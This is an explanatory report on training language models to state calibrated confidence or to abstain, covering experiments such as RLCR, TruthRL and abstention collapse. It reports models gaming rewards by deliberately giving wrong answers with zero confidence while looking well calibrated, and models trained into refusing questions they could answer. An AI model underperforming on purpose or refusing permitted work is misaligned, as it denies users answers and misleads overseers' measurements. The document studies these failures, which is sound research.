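A figure of 96% is implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, only 90% of studies would support their hypotheses. The ordinary papers therefore can't be a fair sample of what psychologists test, and a reader who takes them at face value will be overconfident.

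The comparison was not randomized, so the format may not account for all of the 52-point difference. Many Registered Reports were replications, often of findings that other researchers doubted. But even among the 30 original studies, only half supported their first hypothesis. Researchers might also choose the format for ideas they consider risky, since they know the journal will publish a negative result.

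A different 2021 study, by Courtney Soderberg and co-authors, is evidence against another possible explanation, that Registered Reports are poor studies that miss real effects. In it, 353 researchers evaluated 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers, and the Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, including the rigor of the methods.

Registered Reports resemble the process accountability that improved calibration in the laboratory. Reviewers judge the reasoning, and researchers know this before they have a result to defend. Researchers lose nothing for having been wrong, so they have less reason to hide it.

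### Retraction and failed replication

Some false claims get past reviewers. The journal may later retract the paper, or other scientists may repeat the study and fail to find the same result. Either can damage the author's reputation.

Scientists lose standing after a retraction. In 2013, Susan Feng Lu and co-authors compared the earlier papers of scientists who had a retraction with closely matched papers by others. After the retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to the matched papers. In 2017, Pierre Azoulay and co-authors compared scientists who had a retraction with others who had none, and found that citations to the first group's earlier work fell by 10%.

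These penalties depend on what the scientist did. Eminent scientists faced larger penalties than others in Azoulay's study, but only after misconduct. In Lu's study, earlier papers lost no citations when their authors had reported the error themselves. Honesty may be only part of the reason, because authors who report themselves have usually made a mistake, while many who are exposed by others have committed fraud.

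Failed replications have had much weaker effects. A 2022 study by Paul von Hippel examined 98 psychology papers from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the later articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it. As in the experiments on confident advisers, a bad record did little harm when few people looked at it.

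Scientists may fear being wrong more than they need to. In a 2015 study, Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg asked researchers to imagine a failed replication and found that the researchers overestimated how much it would hurt a scientist's reputation. Admitting the error did less damage than refusing to. In a 2016 study, Charles Ebersole and co-authors surveyed 4,786 American adults, as well as students and researchers. Respondents judged scientists more by how they investigated a question and responded to a failed replication than by whether the original finding was true. Both studies used invented cases, and people may be less generous toward a real rival.

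Even a mild penalty for admitting an error can keep scientists quiet if others are unlikely to discover it. Suppose a scientist would lose ten units of reputation if the error were exposed, and the chance of exposure is one in ten. By staying silent, the scientist loses one unit on average, so one who cares only about reputation will admit the error only if doing so means losing less than that. Harsher penalties for exposed errors would encourage more admissions, but only if colleagues remain lenient toward those who come forward.

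## Training experiments that score a model's stated confidence

A scored track record is the easiest of the four sanctions on people to build into training. A developer can ask a model for an answer and a probability, check the answer, and use a scoring rule to set the reward.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer, and the model earns the combined reward from the theory section, which is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. A right answer at 80% confidence therefore earns 0.96, and a wrong one −0.64. At 30% confidence, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one −0.09.

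The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They trained it using GRPO with 32 sampled responses per question and no KL penalty, so the reward did not penalize the model for departing from its original levels of confidence.

One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers deleted one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The other set had 15,000 math problems with numerical answers. For comparison, they trained copies of the model on the same questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

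| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% right, error 53 | 63.0%, 37 | 62.1%, 3 |
| HotpotQA | six unfamiliar datasets | 53.3%, 40 | 53.9%, 46 | 56.2%, 21 |
| Math | math | 56.1%, 39 | 72.9%, 26 | 72.7%, 10 |
| Math | five unfamiliar datasets | 47.8%, 45 | 52.5%, 49 | 50.9%, 25 |

*Error is expected calibration error in percentage points.*

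On familiar tasks, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point and removed most of the calibration error. On unfamiliar tasks, the correctness reward left calibration worse than before training. The model trained on HotpotQA with that reward gave nearly all its answers 90% to 100% confidence. On unfamiliar datasets, the answers it gave 80% to 90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time.

The RLCR model's confidence also helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA its AUROC was a modest 0.69, compared with 0.50, or chance, for the model trained with the correctness reward. Although its calibration error was only 3 points, the RLCR model often gave similar confidence to right and wrong answers.

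RLCR changes the reward and also makes the model write about its doubts, so either could explain the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested the two separately and found that most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the model trained with the correctness reward to write the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 3 points to 9.

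A developer could instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to predict when the first model's answers are right. This did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with errors of 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on unfamiliar ones. However, it requires running two large models, and its AUROC on unfamiliar questions was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR.

The gains were smaller when the researchers started from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that already answered 61% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. The error was 23 points with RLCR and 36 with the correctness reward. On unfamiliar datasets, it was 17 and 29 points, respectively.

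### Scoring only the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained only the model's confidence, whereas RLCR uses one reward to shape both the answer and the confidence. Their model answered a trivia question and gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the training treated the answer as fixed. The reward was the logarithmic score, calculated with confidence kept just short of 0% and 100% to avoid infinite penalties.

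Training cut the calibration error of Meta's Llama 3 8B on trivia from 35 points to 2 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which the model hadn't trained on, the error fell from 45 points to 11. On commonsense questions, the error was 28 points before training and 29 after, although the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

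Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used no reinforcement learning. When a model is about to state a percentage, it assigns a probability to every number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier score that each number would receive and averages them using those probabilities:

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where qᵢ is the model's probability of stating i%, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then reduces this loss directly. Reinforcement learning estimates the same average from a few sampled responses, so ConfTuner removes that sampling noise. It doesn't remove the slow start noted in the theory section, however, because the push on each percentage is still proportional to qᵢ.

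Training on HotpotQA reduced Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error on that dataset from 48 points to 4, and its average error on four datasets not used in training from 23 points to 13. Qwen2.5-7B's error on HotpotQA fell only from 63 points to 42. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the calibrated policy.

### How a model can exploit the score

Rewarding Doubt fixes the answer in advance, which also prevents the model from raising its reward by answering wrongly on purpose, the loophole mentioned in the theory section.

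Suppose the model's best answer has a 0.3 chance of being right. If the reward is the Brier score alone, giving that answer with an honest confidence of c = 0.3 has an expected reward of −0.3 × 0.7 = −0.21. The model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

Adding 1 for a right answer raises the expected score of an honest attempt to 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, above the 0 for a deliberate error. But a developer who cares a lot about calibration might double the Brier term, which would lower the honest attempt's score to 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. With that reward, a deliberate error scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below one half.

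Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards never give an honest model more, on average, for a worse answer. Suppose a right answer stated with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). The reward must be proper, meaning that a model maximizes its expected reward by setting c equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward of an honest model must also never fall as p rises.

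For a proper reward, a developer can check the second condition just by confirming that a right answer stated with almost no confidence gets at least as much reward as a wrong answer stated the same way. This is enough because the honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers at that confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the difference is smallest near zero confidence.

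RLCR's reward never gives a right answer less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence, though at zero confidence the two are equal. There, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a wrong one. If the Brier term were doubled, the right answer would earn −1 and the wrong one would still earn 0. With a logarithmic term, the right answer would earn less than the wrong one at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer at zero confidence is infinite. The developer can prevent this by keeping confidence above a floor, such as 0.5%, and giving the term a small enough weight.

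A theoretical loophole matters only if the model learns to exploit it during training. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model related to the RLCR model, with each reward on four sets of questions.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
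| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 66.8% | 40.6% | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 67.1% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 63.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 64.7% |

*Share of answers right after training.*

On every dataset, the model trained with the Brier score alone stopped giving right answers. With the doubled Brier term, it gave up completely on DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, and selectively on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. Compared with the correctness reward, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions but from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. This matches the theory, since giving up earns a higher reward only when the model is likely to be wrong. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

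But the same reward did almost no damage on BigMath, even on the hardest third of the problems, where the model was right only 32% of the time and would have received more reward by giving up. Similarly, the logarithmic term led Damani and colleagues' model to give up entirely in an artificial guessing game, but its accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 62% to 60%. Nobody has yet explained when training will lead a model to exploit this kind of loophole, so a faulty reward that causes no problem on one dataset could still cause one on another.

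Calibration measures also fail to reveal that a model is failing on purpose. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, the model with the doubled Brier term had a calibration error of 4 points and an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 6 points and 0.75 for the model with RLCR's safe reward. The model that was failing on purpose scored better on both measures because its stated confidence accurately reflected which of its answers were worthless.

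### Reward shape and the direction of error

Safe rewards can still differ in which mistakes they punish more. Tan and colleagues' reward, described in the theory section, penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it. They placed it at one end of a range, with the plain correctness reward at the other and RLCR's reward in between. A proper reward near the correctness end penalizes understatement more.

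| Reward | Overconfidence on BigMath (points) | On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 55 |
| Lenient toward overstatement | 18 | 23 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 2 | 6 |
| Harsh toward overstatement | 1 | 5 |

The theory predicts this order, but most of the improvement came from moving to RLCR's reward. Punishing overstatement more harshly than that added little, and accuracy on DeepMath was lower, at 26% with the harsh reward compared with 41% with RLCR's. The harsh reward is safe, so the model had no incentive to answer wrongly, and training evidently went badly for some other reason.

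The 2-point figure for RLCR's reward on BigMath combines two larger gaps in opposite directions. The model was overconfident by 19 points on the hardest third of the problems and underconfident by 9 points on the easiest third. The researchers ranked difficulty by how often another model had solved each problem, and this model couldn't see those solve rates. People show the same pattern, which Moore and Healy attribute to poor information, and their explanation may apply here too.

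### Training on real events

The human records that seem most relevant are about events whose outcomes nobody could look up, unlike quiz questions, which have known answers. Several groups have trained models on such events.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about events whose outcomes the researchers knew. The model stated a probability for each event, and its reward was the negative Brier score. This reward doesn't need a bonus for correctness because the question fixes the event, so the model can't score well by substituting one that is sure not to happen.

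The model could still fail to state a probability. One version of the training gave such responses the worst possible reward, −1, and another gave them −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. An honest forecast has an expected reward of at least −0.25, so under either rule the model gains nothing by failing to state a probability.

The improvement was modest. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts it at 5% to 10% of the Brier score in two studies by Turtel's group. It also warns that models trained for long enough may drift toward forecasts near 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping training early. Memorization would explain this drift, because a model that has seen the same question many times can learn its outcome and then scores best by forecasting that outcome with certainty.

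GRPO can cause the drift by itself. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model produces two forecasts, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.03. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores worse by 0.17. The 90% forecast scores worse by 0.01 on average, so training should favor the 80% forecast. But GRPO usually divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, which makes every gap the same size when the group has only two forecasts. The 90% forecast is then rewarded four times out of five and penalized by the same amount once, so training pushes the model to exaggerate its confidence.

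This is the danger of dividing scores in a contest, discussed in the theory section. Bereket and Leskovec traced overconfidence to this division in 2025. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both omitted the division.

Past events cause another problem, because the model may already know what happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that resolved questions may appear in pretraining text. A model that searches the web can also find an article published after the event. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast the same event on a series of dates, proves that its reward favors honest forecasts, but only if no such information leaks in. If it does, the model learns to find the answer rather than to judge how likely it was.

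*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the leak by using questions that are still open. The model searches for evidence and makes a forecast, but training on that forecast has to wait until the event has resolved, just as human forecasters have to wait for the outcome. Over eight consecutive days of training, the model's forecasts improved on a fixed set of 500 test questions.

Even without leaks, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was reasonable. If something with a 20% chance happens, a forecast of 90% is rewarded far more than an honest forecast of 20%, and so is the reasoning behind it. Xu et al. warn that a model can learn to produce reasoning that rationalizes outcomes. Honest forecasting scores higher on average over many questions, but the model needs a large and varied set of questions.

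### Models against human forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.3 in spring 2026 and −0.3 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten.

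*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters in July. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus competition. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, was treating the matter as settled for traditional questions but open for others, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

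Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that the leading systems are usually general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides them through a long research process. They may win because they read more and reason better, so their success shouldn't be credited to scoring stated confidence. The contests also reward overall accuracy, so a system with mediocre calibration could still do well if it had excellent information.

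The evidence for the training comes from smaller models. Xu et al. describe a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. They say this suggests, but does not establish, that a good reward can partly make up for smaller size. They also describe a model trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news stories, and note that nobody has tested it in a tournament against experts.

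### Differences from a human track record

A model gets far more feedback than a person does. In one pass through the HotpotQA training set, RLCR scored 32 responses to each of 20,000 questions. That total of 640,000 is more than all the forecasts people made in the three-year geopolitical tournament. Because the model answers each question many times, training can compare a cautious response with a bold one, whereas a person gets one attempt and has to guess how a different answer would have scored.

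People must also work out for themselves how to respond to a bad score. The finance executives saw outcomes fall outside their ranges year after year and widened the ranges only a little. Training changes the model's parameters directly, so the model doesn't have to notice the problem, accept it or care about its reputation.

This speed depends on having an answer key, and the model also learns the key's faults. HotpotQA counts an answer as right only if it matches the expected text exactly, so a correct answer in different words is marked wrong. The trivia training in Rewarding Doubt accepted answers that shared enough words with the expected one. Damani and colleagues limited their math problems to numerical answers because mistakes by the checking program could make training unstable.

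Some researchers have begun to extend the method. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list three possible answers with a confidence for each, such as 40% for tuberculosis, 30% for pneumonia and 30% for bronchitis. On a set of medical cases, its lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by an RLCR model that gives a single answer. But its top choice was right 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) covers forecasts that need more than a yes or no. Both approaches still need someone to say which answers were right, and most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key.

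For longer texts, Caiqi Zhang and co-authors (2026) trained a model to state its confidence in every sentence, and scored that confidence against a judge's verdict on whether the sentence was factually correct. The judge's errors therefore affect the reward.

The largest uncertainty is how far calibration carries over to unfamiliar tasks. RLCR halved the calibration error on such tasks to 21 points, but people would call a forecaster with an error of about that size badly overconfident. When the researchers sampled several conflicting answers to an unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. Good averages can also mislead. The model trained with the plain correctness reward looked well calibrated on one set of commonsense questions, but only because it stated high confidence on every question and was right about 90% of the time.

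Unwanted habits from training can also carry over to new tasks. Damani and colleagues gave one math model extra practice at analyzing its doubts before reinforcement learning. On other subjects, the model often reasoned its way to the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the instructions telling it not to do this raised its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 44% to 50%.

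There are some signs that models learn more than how to fill in a number. Li and colleagues trained models to state their confidence as percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead. These ratings still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than those of models trained by other methods. But the models were giving short answers and being asked how confident they were. A page of advice contains dozens of claims and usually no confidence ratings, so a model would have to show its doubts in how it words each claim.

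## Training experiments that reward "I don't know"

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer, which is less tiresome for readers than a percentage after every claim. Developers can train this habit by using the scoring from the theory section's quiz as a reward. The model gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the probability of being right is above t = λ/(1 + λ).

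Under GRPO, this reward makes abstention more likely when a group's average reward is below zero. Suppose a model samples eight responses to a question: two right, four wrong and two "I don't know". With λ = 1, the average is −0.25, so training encourages the abstentions, which score 0. With the plain correctness reward, the average is 0.25, and abstentions and wrong answers both score 0, so training discourages them equally.

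### Errors, accuracy and abstentions

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, set λ to 1. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the models documents that might contain the answers. A second language model judged whether each response was right.

| Model | Wrong | Right | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.4% → 16.2% | 45.1% → 38.1% | 9.5% → 45.7% |
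| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.1% → 21.5% | 47.0% → 48.9% | 7.9% → 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.4% → 17.3% | 49.0% → 50.4% | 12.6% → 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% → 19.4% | 48.8% → 56.6% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27.1% → 18.2% | 56.2% → 58.2% | 16.7% → 23.6% |

*Results on CRAG before and after training.*

After training, all five models answered between 16% and 22% of the questions incorrectly. The larger models mostly gave more right answers and abstained less. A 70-billion-parameter model's share of wrong answers fell from 26.4% to 17.3%, while its share of right answers barely changed.

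Some of these models gave more right answers after training, but practice on the questions could explain that. A fairer comparison is with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had the same practice but got no credit for abstaining. On average over CRAG and three other datasets, the copy answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% incorrectly, while the model with the three-way reward answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% incorrectly. The three-way reward therefore led to about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.

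The model with the three-way reward also abstained mostly when it should have. On questions that almost no version of the model could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the copy was wrong nearly every time.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, training a separate model for each of several penalties for wrong answers. Their first task was a logic puzzle in which the model had to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. When trained with no penalty, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gave about 15% wrong answers. When trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it gave fewer than 2%, and it abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

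On difficult competition mathematics, a model with 4 billion parameters gave these results:

| Penalty λ | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 87.6% |
| 10 | 2.75% | 63% |

Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 1 removed five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed one wrong answer for about every seven right answers lost. That second trade is still worthwhile when a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, but few users would accept it for homework help.

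When a model abstains, another model can try to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each puzzle first to the most cautious model that still answered, and passed it to a bolder one after each "I don't know". This got 88.1% of the puzzles right with 2.2 attempts on average. Letting the same model retry after abstaining also helped, raising the score of the model trained with a penalty of 1 from 77.5% to 92.5%.

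### Signs of trouble

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They fixed the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the reward r for abstaining. An agent then maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, which corresponds to λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

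| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen3 4B: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But the smaller model went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining, while the larger one changed gradually. Before training, the smaller model was right on 48% of the questions it answered, and the larger one on 71%. Each kept answering most questions as long as its average accuracy was above the threshold.

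Training can work as intended and still produce a model that refuses every question. At a threshold of 0.65, a model that is right 48% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones maximizes its expected reward by never answering. Jha and colleagues did not test how well the smaller model could make this distinction.

The researchers had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics. Before training, the smaller model abstained on 0.03% of these problems, and after training with r = −0.25 it never abstained. GRPO can't reinforce a response that never appears among its samples. To get abstentions started, the researchers first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, this model abstained on 39% of the problems. It gave 26% wrong answers instead of 34%, but only 35%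 right answers instead of 66%, so it lost about four right answers for each error it avoided.

The grader can also cause a model to refuse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based check, their 8-billion-parameter model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. Such a rule can reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which makes the model look less accurate than it is and probably explains why it abstained so often.

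### How training can overshoot

Che, Yuan and colleagues showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (August 2026) that training can produce a model that refuses questions it could answer reliably. An agent that always chose the action with the highest reward would never do this.

Suppose a model answers half its training questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The penalty is 4.5, so the threshold is 0.82. The average reward is 0.45 for answering an easy question and −3.4 for answering a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy ones, which gives an average reward of 0.225 across all questions, including those it skips.

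Let s be the model's chance of answering a question, v the log-odds of answering, and q the chance that an answer is right. The reward pushes v up or down with strength

s(1 − s) × [q − λ(1 − q)].

The KL penalty pulls v back toward its starting value, v₀, with strength

s(1 − s) × β(v₀ − v),

where β is the weight that the developer gives the penalty. Both formulas contain s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. As the model stops answering, the push from the reward and the pull of the KL penalty both fade.

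This does harm because training cannot adjust v separately for each question. If it could, the model would keep answering easy questions, where the push is upward. An update that makes the model more reluctant to answer hard questions also makes it more reluctant in general. In the example, answering everything loses an average of 1.475 points per question, so the shared push is strongly downward. By the time the model has stopped answering the hard questions, it rarely answers the easy ones either, leaving few right answers for training to reinforce.

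The collapse needs three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average. The questions must share an internal signal that only partly separates them. And the model itself must abstain during training, rather than have an abstention rule applied to its answers later.

The KL penalty, which should prevent such drift, is weak from the start. If the model initially answers 88% of the questions, never answering produces a KL divergence of about 2.1. With β at 0.05, the high end of the usual range, this reduces the reward by 0.11, while ceasing to answer raises it by about 1.3. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would prevent total refusal, because the divergence would then grow without limit as the chance of answering approached zero.

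In the training log, this can look like steady improvement, because the average reward climbs from −1.3 toward 0 even though the model has stopped answering. In theory the model can eventually start answering again, but that may take an extremely long time.

### GRPO's normalization and the lost threshold

GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the penalty size that the developer chose. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions. The answer's adjusted reward is √7 (about 2.65) if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 4.5 or 100.

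Right and wrong answers now count equally, as if the penalty were 1, so training favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half. With a penalty of 4.5, the model was meant to answer only when that chance was above 0.82. Answering a question that the model gets right 70% of the time loses 0.65 points on average, yet training pushes the model to answer it.

The push reverses once answers are common enough for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions to appear in the same group, because the size of the penalty then matters again. Che and colleagues calculate that, on questions between 0.5 and 0.82, the model settles at a rate on the order of one answer per group of samples. The number of samples per question, which developers usually choose for other reasons, therefore affects how often the model gives answers it should withhold.

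Leaving out the division restores the intended penalty but does not prevent the collapse. A common way to speed up training is to discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and sample new ones, but this does not prevent the collapse either.

### Collapse in two real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on trivia questions, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They mixed questions the models usually got right with ones they usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points. The model had to use its first token to choose between answering and refusing, which let the researchers read its exact probability of answering. They trained without dividing by the standard deviation, so this normalization could not have caused the results.

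The researchers tested the smaller model throughout training on 500 questions that it knew well and had not seen in training. Its median chance of answering fell from essentially 100% to under 1% within ten training steps and was still near zero after 8,000. The same happened in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

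In a control run, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. The penalties on hard questions had therefore stopped the model from answering easy ones.

The larger model already refused about half the questions it could answer. It too almost stopped answering within ten steps, and stayed that way for about 6,000 more. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it started answering again, and its median chance of answering returned to 100%, though the average was only 65%. This was a single run, so it is unclear how typical the recovery is.

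TruthRL did not end in total refusal, and Che and colleagues suggest two reasons. With a penalty of 1, GRPO's normalization does not change the threshold. Supplying documents may also have made the questions easy enough that answering all of them did not lose points. The second reason doesn't explain Wei and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG without documents. The model initially answered 30.6% of questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly. Training reduced these to 24.9% and 8.7%, which is cautious but far from total refusal. Perhaps the model was better at telling which questions it could answer than the theory assumes.

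Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on puzzles, and the results differed with the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and then fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything and did not recover.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence in each answer. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, as in RLCR, but gives correctness more weight. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when people use the model, replacing answers below it with "I don't know".

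The Brier score pushes the model's reported confidence, c, toward its actual accuracy, q, with strength 2(q − c). If the model reports 0% on a question it gets right 90% of the time, the push is 1.8, so the reported confidence rises quickly. If a model answers the same question only once in 10,000 attempts, the three-way reward with a penalty of 4.5 pushes it toward answering with a strength of only 0.000045.

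In simulations with a penalty of 4.5, the model trained with the three-way reward answered nothing, even where the best policy would have answered 47% of the questions. Training the report earned 97% of the best possible score there. With the real 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single run with the larger model, 98% of questions passed the threshold by the end, and accuracy was 94%.

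In these runs, a small trained component estimated confidence from the model's internal state rather than from its written output. The difference may matter because training does little to encourage a written percentage that the model almost never produces. RLCR does work with written percentages, but Che and colleagues have not shown that their guarantee holds for written percentages.

Direct comparisons between the two approaches have had mixed results. Mohamadi and colleagues found that, on mathematics, their models scored better than an RLCR-style model whenever errors were penalized. Training abstention directly can evidently work well when the model doesn't collapse, so the main argument for training a model to report its confidence instead is that it is safer from collapse.

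### Grade-school mathematics at four penalties

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked whether a developer can predict if a penalty will lead to refusal. In their abstention experiment, published in November 2026, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved grade-school word problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They treat this as the critical penalty.

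| Multiple of critical penalty | Penalty λ | Threshold | Answered after 100 steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 97–99% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.88 | 0.65 | 97% | 1 |
| 1.25 | 2.93 | 0.75 | 94% | 1 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 0.90 | at most 1% | 2 |

At four times the critical penalty, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a quarter of the critical penalty, it still answered most problems on which its success rate was below the threshold. Whether the model answered depended more on its average success rate over all problems than on its chance of solving the one at hand, as one would expect if its tendency to answer is shared across questions.

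At 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model should have stopped answering if its accuracy had stayed at 70.1%. But training also made it better at mathematics, and within 40 steps it was right on more than 75% of the problems it answered. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining again before the model had stopped. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other, well short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering by step 80.

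Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improvement and retreat. They tested the idea more directly on logic problems where the model could take a sure reward or risk an attempt. In some runs, they rewarded attempts only if a checker accepted them. In others, they rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward, so better attempts earned no more than worse ones. In nine pairs of runs that began below the break-even point, five of the checked runs ended well, and all nine of the random runs collapsed.

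Small penalties thus leave a model time to learn, while large ones can stop it from practicing. The abstention results come from only six runs of one small model, trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The researchers calculate that this division would shift the break-even point in their logic task, but they have not trained a model to check.

### Rewards that adapt

A developer could base the reward for abstaining on whether the model knows the answer, instead of applying the same penalty to every question. Wei and colleagues tried this by sampling 256 answers to each question before training. If none was right, abstaining earned 1 and any answer lost 1. The results were slightly worse than with the plain three-way reward. They suggest that the labels of which questions the model could answer became outdated as it learned, so it was still rewarded for refusing questions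 it had learned to answer.

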